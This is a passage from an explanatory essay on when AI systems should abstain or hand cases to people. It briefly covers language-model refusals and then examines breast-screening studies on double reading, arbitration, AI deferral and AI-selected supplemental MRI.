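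The paper calls these refusals a bias rather than an inability. Whether they were mistakes depends on the user. If an answer has a 34% chance of being wrong, refusing is better for anyone who considers a blank less than 34% as bad as an error. Ruth would therefore want the refusals, while a user who judged by AA-Omniscience's net score would want the answers.

Training can shift a model towards one kind of user or the other. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) penalised models for wrong answers during training. On one logic puzzle, a model trained with no penalty was wrong 62.5% of the time, and one trained with a penalty equal to the reward for a right answer was wrong 4.7% of the time. But the paper also found that refusals that avoided an error read much like refusals on problems that less heavily penalised models often solved, so a user who sees only the refusal can't easily tell which kind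 it is.

Making models larger may not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining when they should, and that the same model could do well on one kind of unanswerable question and badly on another. Its results predate the current models, which guess at widely different rates. This variation suggests that training choices matter a great deal.

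*KGHaluBench* recommends that refusals tell users how to find reliable information themselves. This helps users answer without the AI, much as evidence without a verdict helped fact-checkers where their AI was unsure. After a refusal, a user can also ask the model for its best guess. A guess that is right two times in three may help someone who has to decide now and knows nothing about the subject. But a user who is about to examine the evidence should probably do that before asking, since people in the camera-trap experiment judged the photographs better when they had not seen the AI's guess.

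## Breast screening with further readers and further tests

Breast screening programmes decide in advance where doubtful cases will go, whereas the user of a language model that declines to answer has to look for another source. In many countries, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast (*double reading*). *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the British version. Either reader can propose a *recall*, inviting the woman back for further examination. If the two disagree, further readers decide, a step called *arbitration*. Some centres arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers agree.

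An *interval cancer* is a cancer found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Researchers can re-examine the earlier mammogram to see whether a person or an AI could have found it.

Arbitration and recall both escalate a case. Arbitrators look at the same mammogram again, while a recalled woman may have an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, in which doctors take a tissue sample to test. Whether another reader is enough depends on why the first reader failed.

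### Cancers that only one side misses

The pilot study *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 30 cases to an AI and to 35 readers, most of them radiologists. All the cases contained calcifications, which are calcium deposits that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. Ten of the women had cancer. The AI caught eight of the ten cancers, and the average reader caught 63% of them. The table counts the readers as wrong on a case when more than half of them misjudged it.

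| Of 30 cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most readers right | 18 | 6 |
| Most readers wrong | 5 | 1 |

People and the AI both misread the same image in only one case, a cancer. Unrelated errors would have produced 1.4 such cases on average, so there is no sign here that people and the AI tended to misread the same images.

The study is too small to show much more than that. Lewis and colleagues also chose the AI's threshold on the same 30 cases, which inflates its measured performance. Senior radiologists had picked the cases because they contained calcifications, so the set could not include cancers that left no visible mark.

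van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at what each side misses. From 1,829 examinations that radiologists had read in earlier experiments, they took 26 cancers on which the AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The AI had missed 15, with a median size of 9 mm. Radiologists had missed 11, with a median size of 21 mm. The researchers suspect that people had overlooked fairly large abnormalities or dismissed their calcifications as harmless, while the AI had given small tumours a score just too low for recall.

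If so, each side could correct the other. But the 14 radiologists who re-examined these cancers agreed poorly about what they saw, and ten of the 11 cancers that people had missed came from one hospital's collection. The study also left out cancers that both sides had missed, so it cannot show how common those are.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) measures the overlap between AI and human errors more directly. An AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, 4% of those in the set, and the median human error rate on the same 13 was 62.6%. A human second reader would therefore have caught some of them, but would more often have missed them too.

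### Cancers that neither side sees

The AI's misses overlap much more with people's when the cancers are interval cancers. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, review a Spanish study of 113 cancers, 98 found by screening and 15 interval cancers. The AI flagged all 98 but only two of the 15, even though it flagged more than a quarter of all examinations. It could have added those two to the cancers people found, but the other 13 would still have gone undetected.

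*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined the last normal mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Three experienced radiologists reread them, mixed with 90 mammograms from women without cancer. They judged that 37 of the 119 should have led to further tests and that the other 82 showed no reason for any.

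The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100. It gave 50 or more to 19 of the 37, but to only 11 (13.4%) of the 82 cancers that the radiologists could not see. According to the paper, 13.4% of women without breast cancer also score that high, so at this threshold the AI did no better than chance on those 82. Neither the AI nor the radiologists detected 71 of the 119 cancers.

The 37 and the 82 cancers need different remedies. A *weak reader* misses something that the image shows, so a better reader, human or AI, can take over. An *uninformative image* lacks the necessary sign, so adding readers does little good and the woman needs another test. For Ruth, the first remedy would be giving a damaged page to Martin, and the second would be photographing it under ultraviolet light. Some of the 82 cancers may instead have been fast-growing tumours that did not yet exist on the day of the mammogram,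 so no test that day would have found them.

Dense breast tissue is the best-known reason for an uninformative mammogram. It can hide tumours because both look white. But density is only a rough guide to which tumours will be hidden. In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* (2025), reviewers could not see 195 of 476 British interval cancers on the earlier mammograms, and those 195 were not significantly more common in denser breasts.

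Better reading can also find some cancers in very dense breasts. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading in 105,915 women. Among those with extremely dense breasts, screening caught 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it, so nearly three in ten were still missed with AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Across the whole trial, interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (epocrates, *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial*, 2026). The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

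### Learning when to hand a case to clinicians

When the problem is a weak reader, a program can learn which reader to use. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, learned this from past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*.

For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome, but not the image. It compares how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the score, and finds the range where the clinicians did better. If that range ran from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, clinicians would decide new cases with scores in it and the AI would decide the rest. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking rule worked in much the same way.

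In a retrospective analysis of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Other researchers have since built similar systems, including one for liver scarring described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025). Radiologists were better at recognising the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at early stages. The system reduced the number of cases that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

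A range learned from old cases can go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which a Google mammography AI ran in the background at two London screening services, with thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. The AI proposed recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers proposed 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to change the thresholds after about two weeks. CoDoC's range would need similar checking.

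Learned deferral also cannot add information that an image lacks. It sends each case to the AI or the human readers, whichever is wrong less often at that AI score, even if both are usually wrong.

### Letting the AI decide when the reader is unsure

CoDoC sends cases to people where the AI is weak. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse, using the AI's decision where a radiologist was unsure. Four radiologists in Iran, with two to five years' experience of mammography, each read 300 cases, a fifth of them cancers. They recorded a judgement, saw the AI's output and could then revise it. They could also mark a case as uncertain, and did so in about 14% of cases.

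The researchers used these answers to compare five ways to reach a decision. In the "union" mode, the more suspicious of the two judgements generally counted. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers a method flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. *AUC* summarises both across all thresholds and is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing would give 50%.

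| Who decides | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 83.04% | 67.3% | 87.3% |
| Radiologist, after seeing the AI's output | 83.96% | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| As above, but the AI decides uncertain cases | 84.33% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Union of radiologist and AI | 88.40% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 88.14% | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The paper's abstract reports the specificity of 91.1% for the union mode, but its table and discussion show that this figure belongs to the mode in which the AI decided uncertain cases. The text also gives the AUC for the AI alone as 85.86%, while the table gives 88.14%. In a second set of figures, which treats uncertain cases differently, the unaided radiologists' sensitivity is only 54.8%, which makes the AI's contribution look larger.

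The second and third rows differ only in who decided the uncertain cases. Handing those cases to the AI raised specificity by 4.6 points and left sensitivity unchanged, so it prevented false alarms without finding more cancers. The recall rate was 15.9%, compared with 18.9% for radiologists alone. The union mode found many more cancers but raised the recall rate to 25.8%. Ahmadinejad and colleagues suggest it for places where recalls are cheap and missing a cancer is the greater worry.

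The AI could help because it read the images better than these fairly inexperienced radiologists did. The researchers had left out cases that senior radiologists had classed as "probably benign", a category for findings that need another look in a few months. That probably removed many images from which nobody could have reached a firm answer.

### When arbitrators overrule a correct AI

A second reader who spots a cancer makes a difference only if the arbitrators agree. Warren and colleagues tested this with records from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second human reader's decision with that of Google's AI, then had 22 readers, working in pairs, review the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The records covered the next 39 months, so the researchers knew which women had developed an interval cancer and which had a cancer found at the next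 screening.

The table shows how many cancers at least one reader had flagged before arbitration, and how many were still marked for recall afterwards. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Cancers | Two human readers, before → after | One human reader and the AI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Found at this screening (352) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
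| Found at the next screening (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |

Before arbitration, a human reader paired with the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers found later, 73 more than two human readers had. After arbitration, the difference was ten. Kelly and colleagues had calculated from a larger set of British records that replacing a reader with this AI would raise cancer detection by at least 17.7%, but their calculation did not include real arbitrators. Warren and colleagues included them and found no significant increase.

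The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI: 13 cancers that the original screening had found, 28 interval cancers and 52 found at the next screening. The AI had flagged roughly 105 of the cancers that came to light later, and the arbitrators rejected 80 of those, or about 76%. They rejected its false recalls at nearly the same rate (2,307 of 3,124, or 74%). They were very good at recognising cancers that people had already found, but had almost no ability to tell the later cancers from false recalls.

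Some of the rejections were reasonable. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had not marked the right place. For another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still saw no reason for a recall. The image was uninformative to them, though the AI may have picked up a real sign in it.

The arbitrators' knowledge of the AI may also have worked against them. The AI does not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and in the survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said it was unreliable on cases with earlier images. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed some recalls because they saw no change since the last mammogram, or because they knew that the AI had not checked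 for change. Their belief about the AI was correct, but they could not tell from it which recalls were wrong.

Accepting every recall the AI proposed would have recalled 93 more women with cancer, but also 2,307 healthy women. That is about 25 healthy women for each extra cancer, compared with about four per cancer in the existing process. The overall recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, and some of the 93 cancers might have been too small for follow-up tests to confirm. Warren and colleagues propose instead that the AI should report its confidence, use earlier images and mark fewer harmless spots. They also mention sending its most confident recalls straight to further examination, or offering some women additional imaging.

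### Using the AI to choose who needs another test

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with an injected contrast agent can reveal tumours that dense tissue hides on a mammogram, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone. A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used an AI to choose who should be offered it after a normal mammogram (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI*).

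The AI's score combined three estimates: the woman's risk of developing cancer, how hard her mammogram would be to read, and any signs of cancer in it. The second estimate is a way of knowing where errors occur, because it predicts where reading is likely to fail even if the AI has found no tumour. For 16 of the 36 cancers that the scans later found, the score for risk or difficulty was higher than the score for signs of cancer.

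| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Mammograms scored by the AI | 59,354 |
| Eligible, with scores in the top 6.9% | 4,103 |
| Invited | 3,821 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 |
| Assigned at random to MRI | 663 |
| Scanned | 559 |
| Scan showed something to investigate | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Had cancer | 36 |

The scans found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 women, all of whom had just had a normal result. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that selected women only for extremely dense breasts, MRI found 16.5 per 1,000. Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. At that price, finding each cancer in their trial cost about as much as 155 mammograms, whereas selecting by density alone would cost about as much as 600. Ordinary screening in Sweden finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 200 mammograms, so the scans in their trial cost less per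 cancer found.

The trial did not directly compare the two ways of selecting women, and its participants may have been at higher risk than the Dutch women. A first round of MRI also finds tumours that have built up over several years, so later rounds should find fewer.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents worse ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of women who, within 27 months, had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results, which came out at the end of 2026. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the high-risk women who had the additional MRI. This is much stronger evidence than a count of extra cancers, because women were chosen at random to be offered a scan. However, the trial measured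 late detection and was not designed to show whether fewer women die.

The AI in this trial only had to identify people whose normal mammogram results were less reliable than usual, because a better test was available for them. It did not have to read mammograms better than the radiologists did.

### What escalation costs

An AI that replaces the second reader saves time but creates more disagreements. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people did 46% fewer first and second readings, after allowing for the women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still falls by about 40%. But more of the work goes to arbitrators, who may be harder to find. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and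 Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the gap will reach 40% by 2028.

Further tests also cause false alarms. In ScreenTrustMRI, 35 women had a biopsy that found no cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) puts the false alarms from MRI in women with extremely dense breasts at about 80 per 1,000 scans, or roughly five for each cancer that DENSE found. These harms count against a referral, as does the price of the scan.

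Some women also wait a long time for an answer. Participants in ScreenTrustMRI generally had their scan within three months of the mammogram. In 24 of them, the scan showed something suspicious that doctors could not then find with ultrasound or reach for a biopsy. These women were due to have repeat scans after six, 12 and 24 months, so a few spent up to two years not knowing whether they had cancer.

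Many women never have the further test. Only 34% of those invited to ScreenTrustMRI agreed to take part, and 16% of those assigned to MRI then decided against it. Salim and colleagues estimate that scanning the top 6.9% of women could find 63% of the cancers in the whole screened population that would otherwise appear later. If no more women accepted than in the trial, the figure would be about 18%. In DENSE, too, interval cancers fell by half among the women invited to have MRI but by more than 80% among those who had it.

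### Where there is nobody to ask

Only some health systems use double reading. Kelly and colleagues note that the United States mainly uses a single reader, so a doubtful mammogram there does not routinely get a second opinion or arbitration. An AI could supply a second judgement, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when its result differed from the radiologist's.

MRI is scarcer still. When the first results of ScreenTrustMRI appeared in 2024, no national screening programme included MRI, although the European Society of Breast Imaging recommends it for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts. Gudmundsson (2026) writes in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, a Swedish account of the trial, that MRI cannot be offered to everyone because of the resources it requires. The scanners are often in hospitals rather than breast units, as the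 radiologist Fiona Gilbert told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, and appointments are hard to get. Pregnant and breastfeeding women could not have the scan in the Swedish trial.

Cheaper tests can replace some MRI scanning. Gilbert led a British trial, BRAID, that compared short MRI scans with ultrasound and with mammograms taken after an injection of contrast agent. She said that the contrast mammograms could match the MRI results and were easier for breast units to provide. However, 24 women had complications from the injection, including one severe reaction. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (2025) describes a Japanese trial of women in their forties in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised the share of cancers found from 77% to 91%.

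A clinic with none of these tests could still invite women with hard-to-read mammograms back sooner, which gives a tumour less time to grow unseen, though the next mammogram may be just as hard to read. If the clinic cannot invite them back sooner either, an AI that correctly identifies these women does not change their care.
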